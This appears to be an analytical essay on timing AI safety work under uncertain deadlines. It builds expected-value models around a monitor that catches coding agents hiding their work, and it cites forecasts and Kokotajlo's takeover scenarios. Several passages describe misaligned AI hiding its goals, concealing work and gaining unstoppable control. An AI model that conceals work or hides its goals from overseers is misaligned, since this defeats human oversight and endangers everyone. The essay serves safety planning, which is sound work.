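# How to value early AI safety results when the decisive moment is uncertain

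## The decision and its terms

Deciding when to do AI safety research requires planning under uncertainty. Safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to limit the harm when they do not. Their results help only if developers can apply them before the outcome is settled, and nobody knows when that will be or which event will settle it. Philosophers and forecasters have debated since at least 2014 how this uncertainty should change what people work on now.

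Suppose a small team is building a monitor, a program that reads what an AI coding agent does and raises an alarm when the agent conceals part of its work. At its normal pace, the team will finish in 18 months. With more staff and computing power, it could finish in 12. Developers then need about three months to build the monitor into their systems. So the team is choosing between a working monitor in month 21 and one in month 15, and it wants to know whether gaining those six months justifies the extra money.

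Whether to pay for the rushed version depends on when the monitor has to be ready, which the team may not know even if it understands the monitor completely. If the last chance to influence events falls in month 12, both versions come too late and the money buys nothing. If it falls in month 18, only the rushed version arrives in time. If it falls in month 36, both arrive in time, and the money buys six more months of use, which may be worth a lot or almost nothing.

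The *decisive moment* is the time after which a given safety result can no longer change the outcome much. A *candidate moment* is an event that might be the decisive moment. A common candidate is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how to plan for early and late AI, uses this as its milestone. The *usable date* of a result is the date researchers find it plus the delay before developers can apply it. *Lead time* is the decisive moment minus the usable date, and it is negative when the result comes too late.

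| Decisive moment | Lead time at normal pace (usable in month 21) | Lead time if rushed (usable in month 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | −9 months | −3 months |
| Month 18 | −3 months | +3 months |
| Month 36 | +15 months | +21 months |

The team does not know which row it is in, but it can say how likely each one seems. Suppose it gives month 12 a probability of 20%, month 18 30% and month 36 50%. These probabilities for the date of the decisive moment, pooled over all the candidates, are the team's *deadline distribution*. Its *spread* is how widely the dates scatter around their mean. Here the mean is just under 26 months and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is a little over 10 months.

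### What a result is worth

Suppose for now that each candidate has a known date. The expected value of a result is then a sum over the candidates. For each one, multiply the probability that it is decisive by the value the result would have at the lead time it leaves:

$$EV(U) = \sum_i p_i \, V_i(D_i - U)$$

Here $U$ is the usable date, $p_i$ is the probability that candidate $i$ is the decisive one, $D_i$ is its date, and $V_i$ is the value of the result for that candidate as a function of lead time. The probabilities add up to one if the list of candidates is complete, which in practice requires an entry for events nobody has thought of.

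The crudest choice of $V$ gives the monitor 100 points if it arrives in time and nothing if it does not. At normal pace, the monitor is in time only for month 36, so its expected value is 50. The rushed monitor is also in time for month 18, so its expected value is 80. The 30-point difference is the *premium on early arrival*, the expected value gained if the same result becomes usable a given number of months sooner (here, six). If a funder would pay $10 million for a monitor certain to arrive in time, the rush is worth up to $3 million to them.

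All of the earlier version's extra value comes from the possibility that the deadline falls in month 18, which is neither the mean date nor the most likely one. A team that planned around the mean, month 26, would see that both versions beat the deadline and wrongly conclude that hurrying was pointless.

The all-or-nothing value is too simple. A monitor that arrives a week before the decisive moment probably does less good than one that developers have tested for a year. Value also doesn't have to keep rising with lead time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which deals with when to pause AI development for safety research, allows for knowledge that loses value as models become more capable. In that case, knowledge gained earlier protects more of the development path but has lost more of its value by the time a given later model arrives.

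Lead time can also grow if AI development slows down. A month gained this way adds as much lead time as a month gained by faster safety research, but it may be worth less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) defines the value of a month of delay as the amount by which it lowers cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe. A value of 1 percent means that the month lowers the total by 0.01. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI reaches each level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the dangers of each level for longer, so the value can be negative. If safety research produces no new knowledge in the meantime, the delay only adds exposure. Finishing the monitor early gains lead time without adding this exposure.

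### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date that matters to a planner is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. He argued that this comes before the day on which AI systems take control or cause some irreversible harm, perhaps by years. He was writing about careers. People who expect advanced AI soon tend to avoid plans that are slow to bring benefits, such as a long degree, because AI might take over first. Kokotajlo agreed with this reasoning but thought it should use the earlier date.

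He gave three examples. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to give it goals that people would accept. Other developers will soon have their own agents, which they will release because there is no time left to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned agent will be strong enough to oppose an unaligned one. The takeover might take years, but it can no longer be prevented.

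Another example involves no superhuman system. Weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. The systems make so much money that any attempt to slow them down, or to keep them out of positions of power, meets overwhelming political opposition. People then wish they had done the research, or built a political movement, while the opposition was weaker. In the remaining example, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it makes public debate so tribal that no government or AI project can be convinced to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo added that the people working on the risk might also fall out with one another, or get worse at telling what is true.

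Kokotajlo credited the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had recommended focusing on "the time of action" instead of the time of the event. The examples are scenarios, so they show why a gap between the two times can exist, but not how long it is. A planner who accepts the argument still has to decide whether the gap is three months or five years.

The economic example is perhaps the most awkward for the team with the monitor. Even if the monitor is finished and works, developers might refuse to install it because it slows down a profitable product. One can record that as an earlier decisive moment or as a longer delay before the usable date. Lead time shrinks either way, and the only real mistake is to count the obstacle twice.

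Readers of the post objected that a point of no return depends on the means someone has of acting. One of them compared it to catching a falling ball. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that holds up to 19.6 units can stop it during the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong can stop it during the first four. The objection is correct, and it is why the definition of the decisive moment refers to *a given* safety result. In the example of the confined agent, a campaign to persuade rival developers may already be hopeless when a finished alignment method that is ready to install could still help.

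The same readers also objected that influence declines gradually rather than ending on a particular day. On a pessimistic view, most of it was lost long ago, some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on the problem. Kokotajlo had allowed for gradual loss in his post, noting that it might take several years and might already have begun. He later replied to the pessimists that he measures loss against the influence people have now. That seems the right baseline for a decision, since choosing between 12 months and 18 cannot recover influence that is already gone.

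A probability distribution for the deadline can represent the gradual loss. Suppose the monitor's potential influence declines evenly to zero over 30 months. A monitor usable in month 15 keeps half its value, and one usable in month 21 keeps 30%. If influence instead ends all at once, on a date equally likely to fall in any of the 30 months, the chance that it hasn't ended is 50% after month 15 and 30% after month 21. The expected values are identical, so the team can treat the share of influence lost in each month as the probability that the deadline falls in that month.

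The equivalence holds only for expected value. A funder worried about the worst case may prefer keeping half the value for certain to an even chance of keeping all or none of it. The two cases also differ in what the team can learn along the way, because a sudden end gives it an event to watch for, which a gradual decline may not. Someone still has to estimate how fast the influence is declining. The critics doubted that anyone could summarise that process in a simple form, and expressing the estimate as a distribution doesn't make it more accurate.

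### Not knowing when, and not knowing which

The team may be unsure about the date of an event that it knows to be decisive. It may also be unsure which event is decisive. Forethought's note is mostly about dates: it takes one milestone, the full automation of AI research, and compares worlds in which it arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Kokotajlo's examples differ in the event itself. With both kinds of uncertainty in it, the expression becomes

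$$EV(U) = \sum_i p_i \sum_t f_i(t)\, V_i(t - U)$$

where $f_i(t)$ is the probability that candidate $i$ falls in month $t$, given that it is the decisive one. The $f_i$ hold the doubt about when, and the $p_i$ hold the doubt about which. Adding up $p_i f_i(t)$ over all the candidates gives back the deadline distribution.

If a result is worth the same whichever candidate is decisive, the team needs only the deadline distribution. Otherwise, that distribution can badly mislead the team. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely to be decisive: the full automation of AI research, and a law that fixes for many years what developers must do. The monitor is worth 100 points if automation is decisive and the monitor arrives in time, but only 10 if the law is. Suppose also that automation comes in month 18 and the law in month 36. The rushed monitor is in time for both and has an expected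 value of 55. The slower one is in time only for the law and has an expected value of 5, so the premium is 50. If the dates are swapped, the rushed monitor is still worth 55, but the slower one is in time for automation and is worth 50, so the premium is only 5. The deadline distribution is the same in both cases, an even chance of month 18 or month 36.

This example also has a standard deviation of nine months, although the team knows both dates exactly. Only evidence about which event matters would narrow it, because the uncertainty doesn't come from forecasts of either event.

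In practice the two doubts are linked. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short overview on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives a parallel from climate change. If the climate does great damage within the next decade, the cause is probably an unforeseen feedback effect, whereas damage much later could come from the slow accumulation of warming. Evidence about the date is therefore also evidence about the mechanism, and about which preparations would help. A team that estimates the dates and the candidates separately will miss this link.

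The remaining terms describe how people can respond to this uncertainty. *Leverage* is how much one extra unit of work improves the outcome if a given scenario is the real one. Forethought uses the word in nearly the same sense and treats the scenario's probability as a separate factor, so an unlikely scenario can still deserve a lot of work. *Specific work* is worth much for one candidate and little for the others, like the monitor that is worth 100 points for one candidate and 10 for another. *Robust work* keeps most of its value whichever candidate proves decisive. Training outside testers might qualify, since either a developer or a regulator could employ them. *Hedging* means dividing effort across candidates so that each gets some preparation. *Option value* is the extra value of a choice that lets one act on later information. If the team can work at its normal pace for three months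 before deciding whether to pay for the extra staff, that freedom may be worth something even if the team never uses it.

### From a single date to a distribution

Early writing on the question worked from one date. In July 2014, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* used the median answer from a survey of experts to reason about a danger 25 to 35 years away. A year later, Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gave one probability to AI coming soon and another to AI coming later, which amounts to the sum above with two terms. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* takes the median date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) and the standard deviation of that date as separate inputs, so a user can widen the uncertainty without moving the median.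 Kokotajlo's 2020 post changed which event was being dated. By 2026 Ord, too, was urging people to plan with a broad distribution instead of a single year, and had published one of his own. But these forecasts mostly date a capability, and a planner who wants a deadline still has to estimate how long before or after that capability the last useful day will fall.

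## Listing the candidate moments and giving them probabilities

To build a deadline distribution, a planner lists the events that might prove decisive for a particular result, gives each one a range of dates and a weight, and adds up the weighted ranges. It helps to write the list before looking at forecasts, because most published forecasts are for other events, and a planner without a list is likely to borrow whichever date is easiest to find. A planner can test an entry by imagining that the result arrives a month after the event. If the result would still be worth nearly as much, the event isn't decisive for it.

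### Five events and what they settle

The team with the monitor might begin with a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has promised stricter precautions. Crossing it determines which rules apply to later models. By then, the precautions must exist, along with tests to detect when a model has crossed the threshold.

The results of those tests can be hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined unpublished data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Another of Anthropic's thresholds is met if the company progresses at twice the fastest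 rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Once a threshold has been crossed, no new result can arrive before it, so the next threshold replaces it on the list. Developers also reach their thresholds at different times. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, judged that in October Google DeepMind was still well short of its own alert levels for automated research.

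One candidate moment is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems take over the work that shapes every later system. The monitor would have to be running already, because it would watch the AIs doing that research. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, warns against dating this event by how well AI writes code. Coding is only one part of AI research and takes up a shrinking share of staff time, and AI could lag by many years on the messier parts.

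Developers may also hand safety research itself over to AI systems. This handover would determine whether anyone can trust later safety results, so people need a way to check the work without relying on the systems' honesty. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until hiding them no longer mattered, and that no quick test would reveal the fault. He thought a few months would probably not be enough to solve this. The handover is unlikely to happen on a single day. Ryan Greenblatt, who has tried to automate small safety projects, reports in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that poor judgement was the main obstacle, but he still expected AI to manage many weeks of well-specified safety work soon. Developers may therefore hand over routine tasks long before they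 let an AI decide what to study.

One candidate moment is the decision to deploy a model, which determines who is exposed to it and what it can reach. Tests of the model's behaviour have to be finished and a monitor installed by then. This moment recurs with every new model, and the public release may be the wrong date for it. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, notes that Anthropic was using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release on 7 April. A monitor for coding agents would therefore have been needed in February.

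The period just before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, may be the last in which people can still correct the goals of the systems they build. An alignment method has to exist by then and keep working as the systems improve. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues for keeping this candidate separate from the automation of research. Better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. Progress speeds up without extra computing power only if this loop is strong enough at every step. Recent evidence persuaded Davidson that AI supplies far more labour than he had believed. He is less sure that labour can replace computing power in experiments, so he made a large revision to his date for automation but only a moderate one to the chance that superintelligence follows quickly.

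Last comes the entry for everything else, such as a law or a treaty.

### Which event each forecast dates

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which moved the project's forecast dates much earlier. The forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which they call top-expert-dominating AI, will arrive before 2028.

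The forecasters had several reasons for the change, the biggest being METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate. A planner who adopts the November dates is relying heavily on METR's judgement, although Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends and mostly got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

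Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the project dated it by extrapolating three trends separately: how much AI speeds up programmers, how much money AI companies earn, and how long a task AI can complete. The three dates agreed closely, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Less than three months later, METR's report implied that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under the fastest of the project's models, the chance of this was less than 4%.

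A surprise of this size suggests that the August range was too narrow, though one such surprise doesn't discredit a model. The same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so anyone using them as a deadline has to account for a possible slowdown. If the team accepts a 60% chance of automated research before 2028 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, its own estimate should be 45%.

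Other forecasters give dates for different events. In April, Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that AI research would reach "parity" by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. Parity is the point at which a leading company would lose less by dismissing everyone who works on AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020. He gave about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, a stricter standard under which dismissing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reported a much higher estimate from Jack Clark for the same deadline. Ord's distribution, from the first half of 2026, is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

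The longest forecasts come from a large survey of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses the survey in a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which was later because it also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Changing the wording of the question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stayed the same.

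| Event | Forecast | Forecaster and date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| AI capable of fully autonomous research and development | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Jack Clark, in X-Risk Daily, May 2026 |
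| Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 | Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, April 2026 |
| Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 | Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, April 2026 |
| Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Ord, first half of 2026 |
| Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 | Survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues |
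| Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues |

Averaging the dates in this table would not give the date of any particular event. The planner can combine rows only after matching each one to a candidate moment, and some rows match none. Even an announced event may be hard to match. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". FutureSearch gives only a 43% probability that this fulfils the milestone of that name, largely because it is unclear whether the system counts as autonomous.

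Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions.

Treating a median as a deadline is also a mistake. Ord's median is 2038, and on his distribution a team that planned to finish in 2037 would be too late almost half the time. He puts a 10% chance on the first three years and about 20% on the first five.

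Subtracting one median from another can mislead as well. Greenblatt's median for top-expert-dominating AI is about 3.5 years after his median for parity, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects the step between them to take only about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart than the typical gap because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up. So a planner who dates the run-up to superintelligence by adding the difference between medians to an early date for automation will probably put it too late.

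Where several people have dated the same event, the planner can pool their forecasts by giving each a weight and mixing the distributions. Averaging the medians would discard the disagreement, which is part of the uncertainty. Track records help somewhat in setting the weights. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worst along with the general public. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This favours giving more weight to forecasters who expect faster progress, though perhaps not much more, since being right about 18 months of capability gains doesn't guarantee being right about an event further off or of a different kind. Sarma and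 colleagues add that the field has no settled AGI forecasts against which to check its calibration, and that nobody independent has validated the most influential models.

They conclude that planners should use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, without debating precise probabilities. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. That suits a government that can prepare for several things at once, but the team with the monitor has one budget, and whatever it decides will imply some set of weights. It is better off writing those weights down and checking whether changing them would change the decision.

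### Pooling the candidates

Suppose the team does this in December 2026 and counts that month as month 0. For simplicity, it treats every month within a candidate's range as equally likely. The last two columns give the chance that the event falls after the monitor is usable.

| Candidate | Weight | Range, in months | Rushed monitor in time (month 15) | Slower monitor in time (month 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
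| Capability threshold | 10% | 0–20 | 25% | 0% |
| Full automation of AI research | 30% | 6–36 | 70% | 50% |
| Handover of safety work | 20% | 11–31 | 80% | 50% |
| Decision to deploy | 15% | 5–25 | 50% | 20% |
| Just before superintelligence | 15% | 15–75 | 100% | 90% |
| Anything else | 10% | 0–60 | 75% | 65% |
| Pooled | 100% | | 69.5% | 48% |

Each pooled figure is the weighted sum of the chances above it. If a monitor that arrives in time is worth 100 points, the premium on early arrival is 21.5 points. Automation and the handover each contribute 6 of those points. Automation has the larger weight, but a larger share of the handover's narrower range lies between months 15 and 21.

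The weights are invented, but the table shows how a new forecast changes the results. If the team read the November update and moved the whole range for automation earlier, into 2027, both versions of the monitor would miss that event. The pooled chances would fall to 48.5% and 33%, and the premium to 15.5 points, making this particular rush less valuable.

The table also hides two kinds of spread. A smaller example separates them. Suppose there are only two candidates, equally likely to be decisive. Automation falls in month 12 or month 24, and the run-up to superintelligence in month 30 or month 54, with even chances in each case. The pooled distribution then has four equally likely dates. Its mean is month 30 and its standard deviation is a little over 15 months. The square of the standard deviation, the variance, splits exactly into two parts:

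$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i p_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i p_i (\mu_i - \mu)^2 = 90 + 144 = 234$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of candidate $i$'s dates, and $\mu$ is the pooled mean. The variance within candidates is 90, the average of 36 for automation, whose dates lie 6 months either side of their mean, and 144 for the other candidate, whose dates lie 12 months either side. The variance between candidates is also 144, because their means, months 18 and 42, each lie 12 months from the pooled mean, month 30.

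Research on timelines can reduce the 90 that comes from uncertainty about each event's date. Perfect forecasts of both events would remove all of it, but the team still wouldn't know which event was decisive, and that uncertainty would on average add more variance than before. If the dates turned out to be months 24 and 30, the total variance would drop to 9, while months 12 and 54 would raise it to 441. The average over the four possible pairs is 189, so perfect forecasts remove less than a fifth of the variance. They do better if the two events tend to come early or late together, as seems likely when both depend on the same progress. If they always did, the average would be 153. Learning which event is decisive, and nothing more about its date, would bring the average down to 90.

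New evidence can widen the distribution in practice too. The AI Futures Project was asked how much a year of data would narrow its forecast, and replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise. If progress looked slow, the remaining probability would spread over many more years.

So asking which event is decisive may be more useful than dating the events more precisely. It would help to know, for example, how strong Davidson's feedback loop is and whether developers can reliably check safety research done by AI.

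### Shares of the important decisions

Trevor Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier, proposes that planners estimate when people will make the choices that matter most for the outcome, rather than when AI will reach some capability. A planner does this by spreading 100% of "decision importance" over the years. According to Levin, Greenblatt put roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036.

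These are later than the capability dates Levin takes from the same forecaster, who gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the halfway point is the end of 2034, almost four years after the median for automation. Levin's explanation is that important choices come both before and after a capability arrives. People have probably made some already, and if they avoid the worst dangers, they will later make others about how to use AI's capabilities.

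Levin's example is a two-year policy degree starting in January 2027, which would make someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. A person who took the end of 2033 as a deadline would compare seven years of work with five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is a tie. With the shares, starting work at once covers 60 points of importance by the end of 2036. The degree leaves 45 points, but at 1.4 times the effect they are worth 63, so it comes out slightly ahead. (Levin goes on to weight each period by how much extra work achieves in it, which reverses the verdict.)

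Shares of importance differ from probabilities, although both add up to 100%. If the decisive moment has a 15% probability of falling before 2029, then in January 2029 either everything is settled or nothing is, and after an uneventful 2028 the team still has the whole outcome to work for. If 15% of the importance lies before 2029, 15% of the outcome is settled by then and the team has the other 85% to work for. The expected value of a single result is the same in both cases, as with the gradual loss of influence.

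Greenblatt's 15% is probably a mixture of the two, since nobody knows how the decisions will be spread over time. It could be the average of a 10% chance that 60% of the importance comes before 2029 and a 90% chance that only 10% does. A planner would want to know if the estimate combines cases like these, because there might be some warning that the less likely, early case is happening.

Thinking in shares also helps avoid treating the candidates as mutually exclusive. The weights $p_i$ assume that exactly one event is decisive, but several may matter. Suppose the monitor matters for both automation in month 18 and a deployment decision in month 30. The rushed version is ready for both and is worth 100 points. The slower version is ready only for the deployment decision. If each event carries half the importance, the slower version is worth 50 points. If a failure at either event is fatal,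 it is worth nothing, and the deadline is month 18. If success in month 30 can repair a failure in month 18, it is worth the full 100 points, and the deadline is month 30. The premium is therefore 50, 100 or 0 points, depending on how the events combine, even though their dates stay the same.

The team can at least ask which failures people could repair. A developer can often withdraw a model after a bad decision to deploy it. But if developers have handed safety research to AI systems that hide their faults, people may not find out that anything needs repair.

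## How a result's value depends on when it arrives

The team can use a deadline distribution to work out how much lead time each version of its monitor is likely to have, but it also needs to know what that lead time is worth. Few results have all-or-nothing value, although scoring them that way made the calculation easy. With a more realistic curve relating value to lead time, the extra value of arriving early can halve, and in some cases it becomes negative.

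### Drawing the curve

To draw a value curve, the team picks one candidate moment and imagines the monitor becoming usable on different dates: a month after the event, the day before it, and three, six, twelve and twenty-four months before it. For each date, the team estimates how much better things would turn out than with no monitor, on a scale where the best case is 100 points. It then plots the scores against lead time and joins them with a line. Nobody can make these estimates precisely, but the curve's general shape matters more than its exact heights.

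The curve covers only what happens after installation, such as learning which alarms to ignore. It leaves out the three-month installation delay because that has already been subtracted from the lead time.

The curve of a result's value against its arrival time usually has one of four shapes. In a *step*, a result has full value if it arrives by the deadline and none if it arrives later. This shape suits a test that a developer runs once, just before deciding whether to release a model. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI company Conjecture, describes the whole alignment problem this way, with the deployment of the first "lethal" AGI as a hard deadline.

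A *saturating* curve rises quickly and then levels off. The monitor's value may well follow this curve if its first months in use expose the common ways of concealing work and later months expose only rare ones. An *S-shape* stays near zero at short lead times, then climbs steeply before it levels off. A shared safety standard might have little benefit while only one company follows it, and provide most of its benefit once the main competitors have joined.

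The fourth curve falls at long lead times because a result can become obsolete before anyone needs it. Suppose the team tunes its monitor to the tricks of today's agents and has no money left for updates. A year later, new agents may hide their work in ways that this monitor misses but one built later would catch.

The table applies the four shapes, using invented heights for the curves, to the team's original deadline distribution, with a 20% chance of month 12, 30% of month 18 and 50% of month 36. The rushed monitor misses a month 12 deadline, but is three months early for month 18 and 21 months early for month 36. The slower monitor is in time only for month 36, with 15 months to spare.

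| Shape | Value at 3 months' lead | At 15 months | At 21 months | Expected value, normal pace | Expected value, rushed | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Saturating | 50 | 97 | 99 | 48.5 | 64.5 | 16 |
| S-shape | 5 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 46.5 | 16.5 |
| Falling | 100 | 55 | 25 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

The saturating, S-shaped and falling curves give almost the same premium, about half that of the step, but for different reasons. On the saturating curve, 15 of the 16 points come from the chance that the deadline is month 18. On the S-shaped curve, 15 of the 16.5 points come from the chance that it is month 36, because the extra six months give the result time to spread. On the falling curve, the chance of a month-18 deadline adds 30 points and the chance of a month-36 deadline subtracts 15.

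The same news can raise or lower the premium, depending on the curve's shape. If the team learned that month 18 was no longer possible, the premium would drop to about 1 point on the saturating curve and rise to about 21 on the S-shape. On the falling curve it would be about −21, so the team would do better to finish later even if rushing were free. The shape also affects whether a wider spread of dates raises or lowers the premium.

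### Ord's five effects

A value curve takes the finished result as given, but how much an hour of work achieves also depends on when someone does it. In 2014, Ord described five such timing effects, one that favours later work and four that favour earlier work.

*Nearsightedness* favours waiting, because people closer to the danger can better choose what to work on. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. That person might then find that AI was not the most important risk, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that regulation was the better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

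*Course setting* is more valuable early because a movement heading the wrong way loses more the longer it continues. *Self-improvement*, such as training or better organisation, brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner. *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord suggested that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that fast growth might change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

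The last effect, *serial depth*, arises when each stage of a project depends on the one before it, as in building the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra people can't make up for a late start, because they can't begin a stage until the previous one is finished. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

Ord concluded that people should begin with general resources and course setting, and leave most of the specific research until later. He was considering a danger 25 to 35 years away, and the advice changes when the team's timeline is measured in months. Money that earns a few percent a year takes decades to double, and a movement that grows by 20% a year is only 44% larger after two years, so growth loses most of its advantage. Serial depth matters more, because there may be only a couple of years left. Nearsightedness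 should be less of a problem, because the agents that the monitor will watch probably resemble those already in use. For a candidate moment six years away, more of his advice still applies.

Ord made an exception for some early, specific research, which could show whether a risk was credible, win the respect of academics, or give a movement something to organize around. A reader replied that concrete research also teaches people things that abstract planning can't. These exceptions matter more now than in 2014 because the main argument against early results has changed. It was that later researchers would know better what to work on, and now it is also that they will have AI to do the work.

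### Will later researchers get there faster?

A post by Conjecture criticised the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for playing down the harm of work that advances AI capabilities. Christiano replied in a 2023 comment that time closer to the danger is more valuable, partly because safety research becomes much more useful. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe.

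Christiano added that the average discount was smaller than that, which implies that a minority of early work is worth far more than the rest. In his illustration, a later year was worth only twice as much as a current one. These figures are judgments, like Ord's tenth. Christiano was also discussing the pace of AI development in 2023, and by his reasoning the discount has shrunk as the danger has come nearer.

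Suppose the argument is right, and AI researchers would produce an equivalent monitor anyway. Call the date on which it would be usable $R$. For candidate $i$, the team's own monitor then adds only

$$V_i\big(D_i - \min(U, R)\big) - V_i(D_i - R)$$

If the step curve applies and $R$ is month 24, the replacement arrives in time for a month 36 deadline, so the slower monitor adds nothing and its value drops from 50 points to zero. The rushed monitor still makes a difference if the deadline is month 18, so its value drops from 80 points to 30. The premium is still 30 points. If $R$ is month 17, the replacement arrives in time for both deadlines, and neither version adds anything.

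The prospect of AI help can therefore make a slow project pointless without weakening the case for a fast one. On the step curve, the premium shrinks only if the replacement becomes usable before a deadline that the slower version would miss. Waiting for better tools wouldn't get the team its monitor sooner, since the team can adopt them as they appear. Waiting does save money, though, because the same budget buys more research later.

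How soon the replacement might arrive depends on what AI agents can do unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates this for the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users. Building a monitor into a developer's systems is probably more like writing that code, so AI may shorten the team's research sooner than it shortens the three-month delay.

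Success rates don't measure speed or account for the choice of what to study. In its September report on the same subject, OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. The company hopes to use automated researchers for alignment too, but says it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities.

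*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing their scores. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for a fault on which they had published.

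People proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. If someone now plans to spend a year on a training method for a fault that existing tests can measure, $R$ is probably close.

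### What early results do for later work

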